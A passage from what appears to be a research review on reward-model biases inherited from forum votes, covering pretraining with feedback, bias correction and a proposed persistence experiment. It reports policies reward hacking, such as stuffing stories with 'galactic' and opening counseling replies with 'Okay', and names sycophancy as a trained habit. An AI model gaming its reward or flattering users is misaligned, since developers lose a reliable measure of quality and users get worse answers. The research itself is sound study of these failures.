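Automatic classifiers and rules scored each sentence or line. In the most successful method, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one, much as Askell and colleagues labeled forum answers. The model still learned from the bad text, but the researchers could later prompt it with the "good" marker.

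They compared this with ordinary pretraining followed by the same feedback. The table shows the results for personal information. A lower score means the model's text contained less of it.

| When the model received feedback | Personal information score |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 0.0013 |
| Second half only | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth only | 0.0023 |

The difference was larger when the researchers used another model to search for prompts that would draw out personal information. After ten rounds, the model trained with feedback throughout did about as badly as a fine-tuned model had done after one.

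Korbak and colleagues conclude that teaching a model good behavior from the start works better than having it learn bad behavior and then unlearn it. However, the models that got feedback earlier also got more of it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. It also used tiny models that wrote text instead of scoring it, and none of the feedback came from votes. For this question, the result is mainly a reason to test mixing curated comparisons into the vote stage instead of saving them for the end.

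### Aiming data at a particular habit

If general curated data rarely contradicts a habit, developers can write pairs that do. The corrective pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote helped, but the models still disagreed with people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, averaged over five features. The models' overall accuracy on RewardBench held up.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method for reweighting existing training pairs. Researchers measure how a trained model's biases change when they give each pair slightly more or less weight, then choose weights that should reduce the bias and retrain the model. With forum data, this could correct the vote stage itself, although repeating a run of 15 million pairs would be expensive.

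Other researchers edit the finished model. *BiasReducer* (2026) presents a method that changes only the last layer, where the model converts its internal activity into a score. The method learns which attributes affect the scores, such as length or confidence, and selects corrections for each new dataset. This takes little compute, but Fein and colleagues found that simple corrections of this general kind don't fix some reward-model failures. A political slant that changes direction between topics would probably be harder to remove than a bias toward longer answers.

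Correcting a reward model's known biases may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) added penalties while a policy was training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses and wrote a penalty for any suspicious pattern that the reward model seemed to score highly. A second model then checked every new response, and each penalty that applied lowered the policy's reward by 0.5 points.

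They tried this on story writing and on mental health counseling. The table shows scores on outside tests of quality.

| Task | Reward model alone, best and final | With penalties, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Story writing | 58.9, 54.8 | 62.1, 60.5 |
| Counseling | 3.69, 3.37 | 3.92, 3.80 |

Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay". The story prompts came from a Reddit writing forum, so the preferences used to train the story reward model may have come from upvotes. The counseling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgments, and the policy still exploited it, so replacing voters with experts does not by itself make a reward safe to optimize.

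Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had found. Even after this, the policy exploited the reward model, and training with the penalties produced better results than training on the reward model alone. Developers who add data against known habits would therefore still need to watch what the policy does.

### Which habits are likely to survive

The main evidence that fine-tuning removes most of what votes taught comes from Wang and colleagues. If the useful effects of 15 million forum pairs largely disappear after training on 800,000 curated pairs, it would be odd for every harmful effect to remain. The gap between Llama and Gemma reward models also shrank as preference data grew, even though that gap came from training on much more text.

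However, developers often use far less curated data than that, and the gap between base models sometimes stopped shrinking well before it closed. No amount of curated data will remove a taste that its raters share with the voters. The following predictions combine these points with what is known about each habit, but none has been tested directly.

| Possible habit from votes | What curated data probably does | Likely result |
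|---|---|---|
| A taste for jokes | Annotators mark jokes down | Fades |
| A preference for long answers | Many raters and AI judges share it | Stays or grows |
| A penalty for hedging | Raters seem to share it slightly | Stays |
| Agreement with the forum's majority | Few pairs contradict it | Uncertain |
| Agreement with the person asking | Some raters and AI judges reward it | Stays or grows |

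The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for humor, which is also the habit developers would notice most easily. It is weakest for long answers and false confidence, because models may also learn those habits in the stage that is supposed to correct them.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with one base model and prepare it in three ways. One copy would train on forum votes. A second would train on the same threads, but with each thread's real answer ranked above an answer from a different thread. A third would get neither kind of training.

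Researchers would then fine-tune each copy on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The pairs should be random samples from one curated collection, so that only the amount changes. Researchers would compare the scores of paired answers at every size and, for the two forum-trained copies, also before any fine-tuning.

| Habit | The two answers to compare |
|---|---|
| Hedging | The same correct answer with and without an expression of doubt |
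| Humor | A joke and a plain, useful answer |
| Political slant | Statements on one topic, written by supporters of each side |
| Sycophancy | The same answer with and without praise for the user's opinion |

For hedging and sycophancy, researchers could borrow Bharadwaj and colleagues' method of rewriting both answers, so that a difference in polish doesn't give one away. They would also need to put the models' scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each gap by the spread of that model's scores on ordinary answers. The share of a habit that survives N curated pairs is then:

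persistence = (v(N) − c(N)) / (v(0) − c(0))

Here v is the average gap in the vote-trained model and c is the gap in the copy that saw the same threads without votes. If the difference between them starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.2 after 100,000 pairs, a quarter of the habit remains.

The individual gaps also show where a habit comes from. If v stays above c however much curated data the researchers add, the habit is surviving in the weights. If v and c meet at a high value, the curated data is teaching it. Fine-tuning has removed the habit, as defenders hope, only if they meet near zero. For political slant, zero may be the wrong target where one side's statement is more accurate, so the pairs should avoid settled factual questions.

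Each version would need several training runs, and researchers should also use the final reward models to train small assistants. With 7B models, this would be a modest project for a well-equipped laboratory.

The Qwen team has released both its vote-trained reward model and a version fine-tuned on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so a first step would need no new training. Scoring the same paired answers with both models would show which tendencies fine-tuning strengthened and which it weakened, but not how a model never trained on votes would have behaved.
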